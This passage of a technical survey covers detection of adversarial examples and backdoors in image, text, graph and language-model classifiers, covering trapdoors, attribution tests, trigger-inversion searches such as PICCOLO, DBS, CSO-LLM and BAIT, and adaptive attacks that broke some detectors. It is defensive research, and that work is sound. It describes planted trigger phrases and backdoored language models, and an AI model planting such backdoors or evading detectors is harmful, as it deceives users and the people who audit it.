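A defender can measure this instability by attacking the suspicious picture, which amounts to searching for a counterfactual. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Attack as Defense*, first estimated how far pictures were from the nearest change of label. Clean pictures were about 75 times as far away as adversarial ones on MNIST, and about five times as far on CIFAR-10. The estimate took 450 seconds for one MNIST picture and 1,150 for one CIFAR-10 picture, so their detector uses a faster substitute, the number of steps, n, that an iterative attack takes to change the label.

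The simplest version needs only clean pictures for comparison. It computes

z = (n − μ)/σ,

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the step counts for clean pictures, and flags the input if z is below −1.28. If the counts follow a normal distribution, this flags 10% of clean pictures. Suppose clean pictures take 100 steps on average, with a standard deviation of 30. The cut-off is then about 62 steps, and a picture whose label changes after 20 steps has a z of −2.7.

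The table shows how many times farther clean pictures were from a change of label than adversarial ones. It also shows the detector's AUC when it used the basic iterative method, which takes repeated small steps along the gradient. JSMA is an attack designed to change as few pixels as possible.

| Attack that made the pictures | MNIST, distance ratio | MNIST, AUC | CIFAR-10, distance ratio | CIFAR-10, AUC |
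|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign method | 33 | 0.992 | 1.4 | 0.712 |
| Basic iterative method | 139 | 1.000 | 12 | 0.864 |
| JSMA | 65 | 0.992 | 30 | 0.955 |
| Carlini and Wagner | 8,893 | 1.000 | 770 | 0.998 |

Carlini and Wagner's attack does the most to keep the perturbation small, and its images are the easiest to detect. The fast gradient sign method takes one large step and can end well past the decision boundary. The CIFAR-10 network was also only 80.3% accurate, so an attack could easily flip its clean images. With a better network and a different setup, the AUC for the fast gradient sign method rose to 0.90.

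False alarms can still be frequent. In one comparison on CIFAR-10, Zhao and colleagues used a cut-off that caught 93% of adversarial pictures but could flag up to 26% of clean ones. On ImageNet, the detector caught 95.2% of adversarial pictures and flagged 10.4% of clean ones. The margin on ImageNet was narrow, since adversarial pictures took one step on average and clean ones took four.

The second attack can also recover the right label, which is useful for a car that must still recognise an altered stop sign. In *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities*, Morimoto, Morita and Ono (2026) follow the gradient that lowers the network's confidence in its current label until the label changes. If δ is the smallest perturbation that changes the label of x, then x + (1 − μ)δ has the original label for any small positive μ, so a tiny step back restores it. The defender doesn't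 know δ, but if only two classes have high scores and the network is roughly linear nearby, lowering the wrong class's score moves the image towards the correct class.

Morimoto and colleagues tested seven untargeted attacks on three image data sets, and their method restored the correct label at least 91% of the time for every combination of attack and data set. The lowest rate, 91.1%, was for an attack that changes a few pixels at a time without using gradients and tends to leave pictures farther from the boundary. They expect more difficulty when an attacker chooses a target class that the network considered very unlikely, because such attacks need larger perturbations. The method relies on a separate detector because it runs until the label changes, so it would always replace the right label on a correctly classified clean picture with a wrong one.

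### Unusual explanations

An adversarial picture may also have an unusual explanation, because the network relies on faint patterns instead of features that people would recognise. *When Explainability Meets Adversarial Learning* (Fidel, Bitton and Shabtai, 2019) uses SHAP to calculate how much each neuron in the second-to-last layer contributes to each class. These contributions form the picture's "signature", which has 640 numbers for the CIFAR-10 network (64 neurons and ten classes) and 1,280 for the MNIST network (128 neurons and ten classes). A second network learns to tell the signatures of clean and adversarial pictures apart.

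In one example, an attack made the network label a car as a cat. The signature kept part of the pattern common to cars and gained part of the pattern common to cats. Fidel and colleagues suggest that the surviving parts of the car pattern belong to features that a small perturbation can't easily change.

The detector had an AUC of 0.966 on CIFAR-10 and 0.967 on MNIST. To test it on unfamiliar attacks, Fidel and colleagues left one attack at a time out of the training data, and the AUCs were 0.965 and 0.973, respectively. However, they counted the same algorithm with a different distance measure as a separate attack, so the training data could still contain another version of the attack they left out.

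According to *ML-LOO* (2019), the pixel attribution map of an adversarial picture near the decision boundary always differs from that of the original. Some adversarial pictures lie farther from the boundary and get confident predictions, but the network's middle layers still contain signs of uncertainty. The method therefore combines attributions from several layers.

A defender can also use attributions to decide which parts of a picture to disturb. The attribution-based confidence of Jha, Raj and colleagues (2019), in *Attribution-Based Confidence Metric For Deep Neural Networks*, needs only the trained network and the picture. Let Aⱼ be the attribution of feature j and xⱼ its value. The method makes many altered copies of the picture, resetting feature j to a neutral value, such as black, with probability

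|Aⱼ/xⱼ| / Σₖ |Aₖ/xₖ|.

The confidence is the share of copies that keep the original label. With integrated gradients and a black baseline, dividing Aⱼ by xⱼ gives the feature's average gradient, an estimate of how sensitive the score is to that feature. The method can therefore focus on the few features that matter. Random changes to a large picture would mostly affect pixels with no influence on the label.

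In one example, Jha and colleagues added an adversarial patch showing a banana to a photograph of a yawl, a type of sailing boat. Resetting the most influential pixels often changed the label from "banana" back to "yawl", but doing the same to the original photograph did not change its label. According to *Self Improving Cyber Physical System*, a poster about the method, masking 0.4% of attributions changed nearly 80% of the labels of pictures with adversarial patches. Masking might disable a backdoor patch just as easily if the attributions located it, even though the patch still works when the picture is blended with another.

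Jha and colleagues show their results for adversarial pictures only as curves, which show low confidence for most of the pictures. They give figures for kinds of pictures the network never saw in training: on a digit classifier, only 19% of clothing pictures and 26% of letters in unusual typefaces had a confidence above 0.85, compared with 70% of ordinary digits. A cut-off of 0.85 would therefore flag 30% of ordinary digits.

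### Planting a backdoor to catch attackers

Mu and colleagues observed that adversarial attacks on a backdoored network tend to end up in the backdoor's target class. A defender can use this tendency by planting a backdoor deliberately. Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2019) call such a backdoor a trapdoor in *Gotta Catch 'Em All*. An attacker's search should find this shortcut before it finds a natural weakness, and the defender already knows what it looks like inside the network.

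To protect a class t, the defender adds a faint pattern Δ to training pictures from other classes and labels the copies t. In the simplest version, the pattern is a square of 6 by 6 pixels with random values, blended in at 10% strength. Training minimises

ℓ(y, F(x)) + λ·ℓ(t, F(x + Δ)),

where y is the correct label and ℓ is the loss. The first term keeps the network accurate on clean pictures, and the second teaches it the trapdoor. To protect every class, the defender gives each one its own pattern of five small squares in random places.

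After training, the defender averages the activations just before the final step over many pictures that contain the trapdoor. This average, S, is the trapdoor's signature. For a new picture with activations g, the detector computes the cosine similarity

cos(g, S) = g·S / (‖g‖·‖S‖),

which is 1 when the two point in the same direction. Suppose the signature for "speed limit" is (3, 0, 4). An altered stop sign with activations (2.5, 0.5, 4) has a similarity of 0.99, while a real speed-limit sign with activations (1, 5, 1) has a similarity of 0.27. The defender sets the cut-off using clean pictures, according to how many false alarms they can accept.

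Shan and colleagues tested six attacks on networks with a trapdoor for every class. The table shows the lowest and highest detection rates at a 5% false positive rate.

| Pictures | Classes | Adversarial pictures detected |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 10 | 94.1–100% |
| German traffic signs | 43 | 95.6–98.3% |
| Small colour pictures | 10 | 94.0–100% |
| Faces from YouTube | 1,283 | 94.8–100% |

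The trapdoors lowered accuracy on clean pictures by at most 1.04 percentage points. In a network without trapdoors, adversarial pictures were no more similar to the signature than clean ones, so the trapdoors were drawing the attacks. Trapdoors also caught at least 97% of adversarial pictures when Shan and colleagues raised the confidence setting of Carlini and Wagner's attack, which pushes pictures further past the decision boundary. A rival detector based on the geometry of internal features caught less than 2%. Shan and colleagues suggest that an attack searching for a confident wrong answer is less likely to settle on a minor weakness and more likely to follow the strong shortcut that a trapdoor creates.

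Two theorems are meant to explain the results. Suppose the trapdoor sends a picture to class t with probability at least 1 − μ. Under the first theorem, an adversarial picture whose internal features closely resemble those of a picture with the trapdoor also succeeds with probability at least 1 − μ. The second theorem allows the attacker's pictures to come from a different distribution. The difference is measured by total variation, which is the largest gap between the probabilities the two distributions give to any event. If it is at most ρ, the bound becomes 1 − (μ + ρ). For example, with μ = 0.02 and ρ = 0.03, the attack succeeds at least 95% of the time.

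So resembling the trapdoor is enough for an attack to succeed, but the theorems don't show that a successful attack must resemble it. Shan and colleagues acknowledge this, and their evidence that attacks do resemble the trapdoor comes from the six attacks they tested.

A backdoor check may not find the trapdoors in such a network. Neural Cleanse missed them in all four networks that had a trapdoor for every class, because no class stood out from the rest.

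### What happens when attackers know about the detector?

*VoteAlign* (2026), a paper on a new detector, distinguishes attacks that target only the classifier from adaptive attacks, which also take the detector into account. The detection rates above all come from attacks on the classifier alone. Fidel and colleagues left adaptive attacks to future work. Zhao and colleagues tested some against their step-counting detector and report that the attacks' success rate fell to 0% on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. But for that test they added a second detector for large perturbations and trained the network on adversarial examples, so the result is weak evidence about step counting alone.

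Trapdoors withstood several adaptive attacks at first. Perturbations computed on a copy of the network from before the defender added trapdoors fooled the protected network at most 3% of the time. Then Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher, offered to test the defence before the paper's publication. He and the defence's designers developed two stronger attacks, and both broke the basic version. One succeeded nearly 90% of the time on handwritten digits even with the detector running. Having the detector compare only a random 5% of the neurons cut this to about 40%.

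An explanation-based detector for face-recognition networks, proposed in *Attacks Meet Interpretability* (Tao et al., 2018), did worse. It finds the neurons that respond to recognisable features, such as the eyes and nose, then strengthens them and weakens the others. It flags an input if the altered network classifies it differently from the original, on the assumption that the original relied on something other than the face. Tao et al. reported detection rates between 85% and 98% for several attacks.

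*Is AmI (Attacks Meet Interpretability) Robust to Adversarial Examples?* (Carlini, 2019) found AmI "completely ineffective". Its detection rate on untargeted attacks fell to 0%, even when the attacks were not designed to evade it.

Ma and Ye (2025), in *Enhancing Adversarial Example Detection Through Model Explanation*, traced part of the disagreement to a setting that controls how much the method strengthens neurons. At its default value of 60, they measured detection rates of only 19% to 66%. They could match the published rates by choosing a different value between 8 and 19 for each attack, but a defender doesn't know which attack to expect. The results also varied with the operating system and software framework.

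In Ma and Ye's rerun of Carlini's test, the detector missed three pictures at the default setting but caught them at a value of 5. Ma and Ye take this as a sign that the method can work with the right setting. However, at 5 the detector flagged almost everything. Of 6,705 pictures that they had tried to turn into adversarial examples, 1,320 fooled the original network, and the detector flagged all 1,320. It also flagged 4,948 (92%) of the 5,385 that the network still classified correctly. Tao and co-workers' test set contained only adversarial pictures, so it could not have revealed false alarms.

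### Why robust detection is nearly as hard as robust classification

Tramèr (2021) proves in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that, if computing time doesn't matter, the best defence that can reject an altered stop sign withstands perturbations at most twice as large as the best defence that must still recognise it.

A detector is robust on a picture x at distance ε if it labels x correctly and, for every altered picture within ε of x, either gives the correct label or rejects the picture. The theorem is that any such detector can be used to build a classifier that never rejects a picture and correctly labels every altered picture within ε/2 of x.

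The classifier works as follows. Given an altered picture x̂, it runs the detector and uses the detector's label if there is one. If the detector rejects x̂, the classifier searches all the pictures within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the detector accepts, and uses that picture's label. The search can't fail, because the original x is within ε/2 and the detector accepts it. Whatever picture x′ the search finds, the triangle inequality gives

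d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε.

The detector is robust at that distance and has accepted x′, so its label for x′ must be correct. Similarly, an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

A second theorem covers the other direction, building a detector from a classifier that is robust at distance ε/2. The detector rejects any picture whose label some change of at most ε/2 would flip. If an attacker moves x by ε to a picture with a wrong label, the picture halfway between x and the altered picture still has the correct label, so the detector rejects the attack. This is an ideal version of Zhao and colleagues' test, with a perfect search in place of a step count. It also rejects every clean picture that has a differently labelled neighbour within ε/2. With an ordinary network that could be most clean pictures, so the test works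 well only if the classifier is already robust.

The first construction isn't practical, because finding an acceptable picture near x̂ can be an intractable optimisation problem for a neural network. Tramèr still considers the theorem informative, because computing power doesn't seem to be what limits robust classifiers. On CIFAR-10, networks trained on adversarial examples can reach 100% robust accuracy on their training pictures but do much worse on new ones, which suggests that they need more data. The construction uses the finished detector unchanged and needs no extra training pictures, so a very robust detector would imply a very robust classifier from the same data. Whether unlimited computing power could produce such a classifier in some other way is an open question.

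Tramèr used this to check the published results of 14 detectors, and 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than any known at the time. One detector's results on CIFAR-10 implied 75% robust accuracy at a distance of 1.45, where the best classifier had 30%. Most of the 14 detectors had been tested only against fixed attacks, and later attacks broke several of them. Tramèr left out papers that gave only an AUC, because an AUC doesn't give a useful bound on robust accuracy.

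*Attribution-driven Causal Analysis for Detection of Adversarial Examples* (2019), a forerunner of attribution-based confidence, introduced one of the two detectors with plausible results. The detector masks the most influential features step by step. Its ImageNet results implied a robust accuracy of at least 30%, compared with 55% for the best classifier at half the distance.

Results with mathematical guarantees fit the factor of two closely. On CIFAR-10, one classifier had a guaranteed accuracy of 39% when no pixel changed by more than 4/255 of its range, and a separate detector had 37% at twice that limit, 8/255.

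The theorem does not cover adversarial patches, because people usually measure a patch by the number of adjoining pixels it covers, and this measure doesn't obey the triangle inequality that the proof needs. The theorem also doesn't directly limit a detector that only has to recognise a planted trigger, since the theorem assumes the detector must withstand every change within the given distance.

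## Does the method carry over to text, graphs and language models?

The method partly carries over. A search for a change that flips the label can find backdoors in text and graph classifiers, but it needs more adaptation than it does for images. Text is made of separate words, so a search can't follow a gradient in small steps from one word to another, and a single ordinary word can change the correct label. For language models that write free text, one very successful detector looks for the attacker's output instead of the trigger.

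### Why words are harder to search than pixels

A text classifier splits a text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and looks up an embedding for each one. BERT, a widely used text network, has about 30,000 tokens, each with an embedding of 768 numbers. Everything after the lookup is differentiable, so a search can follow the gradient to a better embedding, but hardly any of the embeddings it could reach belong to a real word. *PICCOLO* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from a TrojAI model whose trigger was the word "immensity". A search found an embedding that changed the labels of all 20 sentences, but the nearest real word, "lankan", worked only 25% of the time.

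Trying every combination of tokens is infeasible for longer triggers. Some language models have a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, which allows more than three quadrillion three-token sequences.

The other difficulty is that an added word can change what the text means. Adding "magnificent" to a bad review makes it more positive. By Freiesleben's misclassification criterion, such a word isn't a trigger, because the new label may be right. A search that ranks words only by how strongly they change the label will find these words first. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *CSO-LLM* that the strongest words for "positive" in a clean network for film reviews included "loves" and "masterpiece", and the strongest for "negative" included "awful" and "avoid".

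### Searching over mixtures of words

PICCOLO represents an unknown word as a list of probabilities, one for each word in the vocabulary. If one probability is 1 and the rest are 0, the network behaves exactly as it would with that word. Otherwise, the network receives a mixture of words, which PICCOLO can adjust gradually using the gradient. PICCOLO inserts the unknown word into a few clean sentences and changes the probabilities until the network mislabels those sentences.

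The result is rarely a single word, and the real trigger may be a whole sentence of unknown length. PICCOLO therefore tests how sharply the network reacts to each of the most probable words, rather than trying to reconstruct the trigger exactly. The test examines how the network's internal summary of a sentence encodes the word's presence, and how strongly the final classifier relies on that encoding. PICCOLO flags the model if this reliance is strong for any of the words, so finding one word of a long trigger can be enough.

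Liu and colleagues tested PICCOLO on 3,839 models, about half of them backdoored, covering seven network designs and 17 kinds of backdoor. PICCOLO's AUC was about 0.9, compared with 0.70 for GBDA, an attack on text classifiers that they adapted to look for triggers, and 0.53 for T-miner, which trains a second network to insert trigger-like words.

A later method, DBS, pushes the mixture towards a single token. *Constrained Optimization with Dynamic Bound-scaling for Effective NLP Backdoor Defense* (2022) introduced it. DBS gives each token i a score aᵢ and turns the scores into weights:

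wᵢ = exp(aᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(aⱼ/T),

where T is called the temperature. Suppose three tokens have scores of 2, 1 and 0. At a temperature of 1, their weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. At 0.25, they are 0.98, 0.02 and almost 0, so the mixture is nearly a real token.

A search that starts at a low temperature tends to get stuck on a token that has little effect, so DBS starts at a higher temperature and lowers it gradually. Reese and colleagues explain that the true trigger should be the best solution at every temperature, so the search can narrow without excluding it.

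DBS was more accurate than all four methods it was compared with on 1,584 TrojAI text models and 120 models with stealthier backdoors. Using the recovered triggers to repair models cut the attack success rate from 98.7% to 5.8%. Purdue University's team, which developed PICCOLO and DBS, had an AUC of 0.92 to 0.94 in all five of TrojAI's text rounds, slightly higher than K-Arm's on images.

Both methods have more trouble when the trigger has no fixed words. An attack called Hidden Killer uses sentence structure as its trigger, turning "there is no pleasure in watching a child suffer" into "when you see a child suffer, there is no pleasure". Liu and colleagues report an AUC of about 0.9 for this attack too. But *CLIBE* (2024) argues that success depends heavily on which clean sentences the defender uses. A recurring phrase such as "when you" activates the backdoor in only some texts, and a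 random sample is unlikely to contain enough of those texts. If the trigger is a writing style, there may be no recurring phrase to find.

*LMSanitator* (2023) reports another weakness, that PICCOLO's search rarely converged on backdoors an attacker had planted in a general-purpose text network before anyone trained it for a particular task.

### Finding the trigger word in one text

When a text already contains a trigger, attribution can help locate it, as it can for images. Das, Chen and Bhuyan (2025), in *Unmasking Backdoors*, combine two kinds of evidence in a method called X-GRAAD. The first is attention. Networks such as BERT use attention weights to set how much each token draws on every other token, and triggers tend to receive an unusually large share. The second is the gradient, which shows how sensitive the predicted class's score is to each token. The score of token k is

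(Aₖ − Ā)·(Gₖ / Ḡ),

where Aₖ is the total attention that the token receives, averaged over the network's layers, and Gₖ is the size of its gradient. Ā and Ḡ are the averages over the text. Ā is always 1, because the weights that each token gives out add up to 1.

Suppose a trigger receives a total attention of 4 and has a gradient five times the average. Its score is (4 − 1) × 5 = 15. An ordinary word with an attention of 1.2 and a gradient 1.5 times the average scores only (1.2 − 1) × 1.5 = 0.3. X-GRAAD flags a text if its highest token score exceeds the 95th percentile for clean texts. It then inserts or replaces one or two characters in the suspicious token and classifies the text again.

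Das and colleagues tested three attacks on three data sets of film reviews and news articles. On BERT, X-GRAAD cut the attack success rate to 0% in all nine combinations. Results on other networks were less consistent. On DeBERTa, between 2.1% and 48.5% of attacks still succeeded. In one test on ALBERT, a smaller network, 20.1% succeeded and accuracy on clean texts was 81.5%, while the other defences kept it at 91% or more.

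At this cut-off, X-GRAAD flags about 5% of clean texts. For ALBERT, Das and colleagues lowered the cut-off to the 65th percentile, which flags about 35%. A false alarm usually does little harm, because the text loses at most a character or two.

The method also works on some multi-word triggers. With the trigger "a crimson echo", the network relied mainly on "crimson", and changing the suspicious token cut the attack's success rate from 100% to 5.8%. This fits PICCOLO's assumption that a backdoored network reacts sharply to only a few of the trigger's words. Most of the tests used rare strings such as "cf" and "mb", and none included triggers based on sentence structure or style, which may not depend on any one token.

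### Counterfactual graphs

Graphs are discrete too, since an edge either exists or doesn't. *DMGNN* looks for triggers in neural networks that classify the nodes of a graph, such as the papers in a citation network. An attacker plants these triggers by attaching a few extra nodes or edges to a target node and changing its label.

DMGNN makes its counterfactuals with a diffusion model. It adds noise by randomly changing edges, then trains a second network to rebuild the graph with a different label. If p is the probability that the classifier still gives the original label, the training minimises

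−λ·log(1 − p) + L,

where L measures how far the rebuilt graph departs from the original. When p falls from 0.9 to 0.1, −log(1 − p) falls from 2.30 to 0.11. With λ set to 0.1, the search still has a strong reason to keep the graph realistic.

To rule out real features of the new class, DMGNN checks whether adding the same subgraph to examples from other classes consistently makes the classifier assign them to one class. If it does, DMGNN treats that class as the target. It then generates several versions of the subgraph and deletes the one whose removal makes the classifier most confident in a different class.

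The tests covered three attacks on four data sets, with 3% of the training data poisoned. DMGNN cut the attacks' success rate from 86–96% to 0.5–2.5%, while accuracy fell by at most 3.4 percentage points. One attack makes its trigger nodes resemble ordinary ones, and it still succeeded 87–90% of the time against a simpler defence that removes edges between dissimilar nodes.

The counterfactual search was essential, because without the term that rewards a changed label, the same attack still succeeded 71.8% of the time on one data set. The paper reports only attack success and accuracy, so it isn't clear how often DMGNN deletes harmless parts of a graph. DMGNN also needs the poisoned training data.

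### Language models used as classifiers

A language model can act as a classifier if its answer must be one of a few fixed words, such as "positive" or "negative" for the sentiment of a review. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Inverting Trojans in LLMs*, looked for an innocuous trigger phrase, "Tell me seriously", in such a model.

For a suspected target class t, the search looks for a phrase z that minimises M(z) + λK(z). M is the average probability of the correct answer minus the average probability of t when z is added to reviews from other classes. A low M means the phrase pushes the model strongly towards t. K is the cosine similarity between the model's internal response to z alone and its response to real reviews of class t. If t is the positive class, a word such as "magnificent" should receive a large penalty because it resembles positive reviews.

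The search first excludes about 3,000 tokens per class that the model associated strongly with that class before it was trained on reviews. It ranks the remaining tokens, keeps the best 20, tries adding each of the other tokens to them, and again keeps the best 20. For a three-token phrase, it tests a few million candidates instead of 27 trillion. However, it may discard the trigger's first token too early.

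Li and colleagues tested the method on five clean and five backdoored versions of Flan-T5-small, a language model from Google. The token "seriously" was among the top five tokens for every backdoored model. They show the final ranking for two models, and the full trigger came first in one and second in the other. The scores separated the backdoored models from the clean ones, but ten models are too few to estimate a false alarm rate.

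CSO-LLM, the same group's later method, tests more models and changes the penalty, adapting an idea from their work on image classifiers. The new penalty is the average of

cos(φ(x + z) − φ(x), φ(x′) − φ(x)),

where φ gives the model's internal features, x is a text from another class and x′ is a real text from the suspected target class. The first difference is the shift that the phrase causes, and the second is the shift that would turn x into a real member of the class. A word that properly changes the meaning should move the features in roughly that second direction.

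In one backdoored model, "Effective" had an M of 0.241 and a penalty of 0.327, while "seriously" had an M of 0.798 and a penalty of 0.100. By M alone, "Effective" ranked first and "seriously" 830th. Adding the penalty to M with a weight of λ = 50 gave total scores of 16.6 and 5.8, which moved "Effective" down to 2,354th and "seriously" up to second.

One version of CSO-LLM searches over real tokens, and the other searches over embeddings, which is faster but can't identify the trigger. To choose λ and the layer for φ, the defender plants a backdoor with a known trigger in copies of the suspect model and checks which settings let the search find it.

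The table combines results for two triggers, "Tell me seriously" and the single token "mb". Alibaba's language model Qwen3-4B sorted questions into seven topics, and Flan-T5-small sorted film reviews into two classes. A detection counts only if the method also identifies the right target class.

| Method | Qwen3-4B, backdoored models detected | Qwen3-4B, clean models flagged | Flan-T5-small, backdoored models detected | Flan-T5-small, clean models flagged |
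|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSO-LLM, tokens | 38 of 40 | 1 of 10 | 77 of 80 | 0 of 10 |
| CSO-LLM, embeddings | 35 of 40 | 2 of 10 | 71 of 80 | 1 of 10 |
| CSO-LLM without the penalty | 0 of 40 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 80 | 10 of 10 |
| DBS | 15 of 40 | 9 of 10 | 21 of 80 | 7 of 10 |
| PICCOLO | 1 of 40 | 0 of 10 | 54 of 80 | 0 of 10 |

The token version also recovered 55 of the 60 tokens in the longer trigger on Qwen3-4B, compared with three for PICCOLO and one for DBS. The comparison may be unfair to PICCOLO, which did far better in its own tests. Li and colleagues had to adapt the older methods to these models and changed some settings, such as reducing PICCOLO's trigger length from seven to three. PICCOLO also raised no false alarms in these two tests, so a lower cut-off might have caught more backdoors.

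Searching over tokens is slow. On a model with 0.6 billion weights, it took 1,400 minutes, compared with 20 for the embedding version and eight for DBS.

An attacker who knows about the penalty can choose a trigger that resembles the target class. CSO-LLM's token version still detected all ten models with the trigger "magnificent", but both versions missed all ten with "fabulous magnificent". But this attack is less well hidden. Other words of praise also activated the backdoor, with a median success rate of 42%, compared with 13% for the models triggered by "Tell me seriously". A filter that removes out-of-context words also caught both trigger words.

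### When the output is free text

Neural Cleanse can search for a trigger for every class because an image classifier has a fixed list of classes. A model that writes free text has no such list. Even for outputs of only seven tokens, a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens would require the defender to search for a trigger for each of 32,000⁷ possible outputs.

*BAIT* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) searches for the attacker's output instead of the trigger. A language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. If an attacker trains the model to give the same sentence whenever the trigger appears, it also learns to predict each word of that sentence from the previous ones. The first word can then be enough to make the model produce the rest, even without the trigger.

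BAIT adds each token in the vocabulary to the end of about 20 ordinary prompts and checks how the model continues. After "Click", a backdoored model might continue every prompt with the same malicious link, while a clean model's continuations might vary with the prompt. BAIT follows several likely continuations at each step, drops those where the model is very uncertain, and flags the model if one sequence has a high enough average probability across the prompts. It needs the model's next-token probabilities but not its weights.

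Reese and colleagues report that BAIT had an AUC of 0.98 on 125 language models, compared with an average of 0.61 for five methods that search for a trigger and an output together. The published paper gives the same figures for 153 models. BAIT also had a perfect AUC in TrojAI's language-model round.

Yet Reese and colleagues conclude that language models make traditional detection methods "obsolete and computationally infeasible". They point to the number of possible inputs and to subtle triggers, such as an abstract concept or the context of a conversation. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026) cites evidence that the number of poisoned examples an attack needs stays nearly constant as models grow.

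The two findings are compatible because BAIT doesn't search for the trigger. The poor results of the five other methods support the finding about methods that do. BAIT can work even if the trigger is subtle, as long as the attacker always wants the same output. Most of the backdoors in its tests had fixed target sentences of 5 to 20 words. If an attacker instead trains a model to write insecure code, the same flaw can take many forms, and BAIT may have no single sequence to find.

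## Why do clean classifiers look backdoored?

A small patch, called a natural trigger, can sometimes make a network that nobody has tampered with classify most pictures of one class as another. Like a planted trigger, it is small and works on many pictures, so searches such as Neural Cleanse often can't distinguish the two and flag a clean model.

### Where natural triggers come from

Some classes differ in only one strong feature. *EX-RAY* (Liu, Shen et al., 2021) describes a clean ImageNet classifier in which a 25-by-25-pixel patch resembling a junco's eyes and beak made the model classify 78% of hummingbirds as juncos. In a clean TrojAI model, two classes of artificial traffic sign were both blue octagons with different small symbols in the middle. ABS, the scanner that raises the activations of suspicious neurons, found a patch resembling the second class's symbol. Both ABS and Neural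 Cleanse reported a backdoor.

Training data can also contain shortcuts. TrojAI's researchers give the example of satellite photographs in which schools often have a soccer field and military bases rarely do. A network trained on them may label a base with a soccer field as a school, and an army could build a field to cause this mistake.

Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, searched 56 ordinary models from the internet and found 315 natural triggers, with at least one in every model. One ImageNet classifier assigned 93.8% of the 50,000 validation pictures to a single class when a patch covered 0.9% of each picture. In a sentiment classifier, adding the word "tomatoes" flipped the predictions for 90% of the test reviews in two film-review collections. Tao and colleagues attribute natural triggers mainly to the make-up of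 the training data.

The scanner's settings also affect the number of false alarms. The planted polygons in TrojAI's second round covered between 85 and 3,200 pixels, so a scanner must allow large patches to find them all. But a large patch can contain most of an object. With a limit of 3,200 pixels, ABS flagged more than 400 of the 552 clean models.

A clean model can also look unusual just because of its training settings. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a detector that examines how fine-tuning changed a language model's weights. The detector wrongly flagged two of six clean models, both trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate. Rescaling the weight changes to a typical size removed both false alarms.

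### Comparing the trigger with the target class

Ex-Ray checks whether a candidate trigger consists of features that already distinguish the two classes. It starts with a trigger from another scanner that turns pictures of class V into class T. It then splits the network at an inner layer into a part g, which produces features, and a part h, which turns them into a label. For a picture a from class V and a picture b from class T, it looks for the smallest mask M for which

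h((1 − M)·g(a) + M·g(b)) = T

h((1 − M)·g(b) + M·g(a)) = V.

The mask has a value between 0 and 1 for each feature. Exchanging the masked features between the two pictures must swap their labels. The search starts with every value at 1, which exchanges all the features, and then shrinks the mask. The search fits one mask to many pairs of pictures, so the mask describes the difference between the classes rather than between two particular pictures.

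Ex-Ray then repeats the search with clean pictures of class V and the same pictures carrying the trigger. If M₁ is the mask for the two classes and M₂ the mask for the trigger, Ex-Ray calls the trigger natural when

Σ min(M₁, M₂) > β·min(Σ M₁, Σ M₂),

where β is a cut-off between 0 and 1. Suppose M₁ is (1, 0.8, 0.2, 0, 0). A trigger with the mask (1, 0.5, 0, 0.5, 0) has an overlap of 1.5 out of a possible 2, or 75%. One with the mask (0.2, 0, 0, 0.9, 0.9) has an overlap of only 10%. With β at 0.5, Ex-Ray would dismiss the 75% match as natural and keep the 10% match as a likely backdoor.

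The exchange has to work in both directions because a trigger can also change a label by suppressing features of V, without adding any of T. In one clean model, the trigger resembled the target's central symbol, yet the masks that only had to turn V into T had just one entry in common. The masks that had to work in both directions overlapped heavily.

Two searches can still find distinct masks for the same difference. Ex-Ray therefore also classifies a trigger as natural if each mask can replace the other and still produce the intended labels more than 80% of the time. It classifies a model as clean if all the candidate triggers are natural.

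The table shows how many models ABS flagged alone and with Ex-Ray. Liu and colleagues deliberately let ABS search for large patches, which produced many false alarms for Ex-Ray to remove.

| TrojAI round and trigger | Backdoored, ABS | Backdoored, with Ex-Ray | Clean, ABS | Clean, with Ex-Ray |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, polygon | 254 of 276 | 198 | 218 of 552 | 19 |
| 2, filter | 260 of 276 | 204 | 293 of 552 | 32 |
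| 3, polygon | 235 of 252 | 200 | 208 of 504 | 46 |
| 3, filter | 213 of 252 | 149 | 334 of 504 | 39 |
| 4, polygon | 137 of 143 | 105 | 355 of 504 | 53 |
| 4, filter | 331 of 361 | 242 | 376 of 504 | 46 |

Ex-Ray removed 78% to 91% of the false alarms, but it also dismissed 15% to 30% of the backdoors that ABS had found. On the official test models, with tuned settings, it raised ABS's AUC from 0.74 to 0.89 in round 2, from 0.82 to 0.90 in round 3 and from 0.55 to 0.90 in round 4.

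Ex-Ray also helped other scanners. On round 2 models with polygons, it cut Neural Cleanse's false alarms from 332 to 73 but also cut its correct detections from 180 to 127. Overall, accuracy rose from 48% to 73%. (The paper's text gives 44.7% and 70.8%, but the counts match the higher figures in its table.) One team's detector was already 85.8% accurate because it included a trained classifier, and Ex-Ray raised that only to 88.2%.

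Attribution methods were a weaker filter than Ex-Ray. Liu and colleagues used several of them to pick the neurons that mattered most for the target class and for the triggered images, then compared the activations. This removed many false alarms but generally also removed more of the real backdoors. Their explanation is that attribution finds what matters to a class, whereas Ex-Ray finds what separates one class from another.

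Ex-Ray can also make it practical to search for larger triggers. Some attacks activate the backdoor with whole objects, such as a car and an aeroplane together. When ABS searched for such large triggers, it found all five backdoored models but also flagged all 20 clean ones. Ex-Ray reduced the false alarms to four and kept all five detections.

Ex-Ray can miss a backdoor when the trigger shares features with the classes. In one backdoored model, the source and target signs differed mainly in border color, red or white, and the planted trigger was a red polygon, so Ex-Ray dismissed it. Ex-Ray can also fail to clear a clean model. In one, the two classes were so alike that an almost arbitrary patch changed the label. The patch resembled neither sign, so Ex-Ray still flagged the model as backdoored.

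### Steering the search away from a class's own features

Ex-Ray examines a trigger after the search finds it. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (Yang, Miller and Kesidis, 2025) instead changes the search so that it is less likely to end at a natural trigger. CSO-LLM later adapted the idea to language models.

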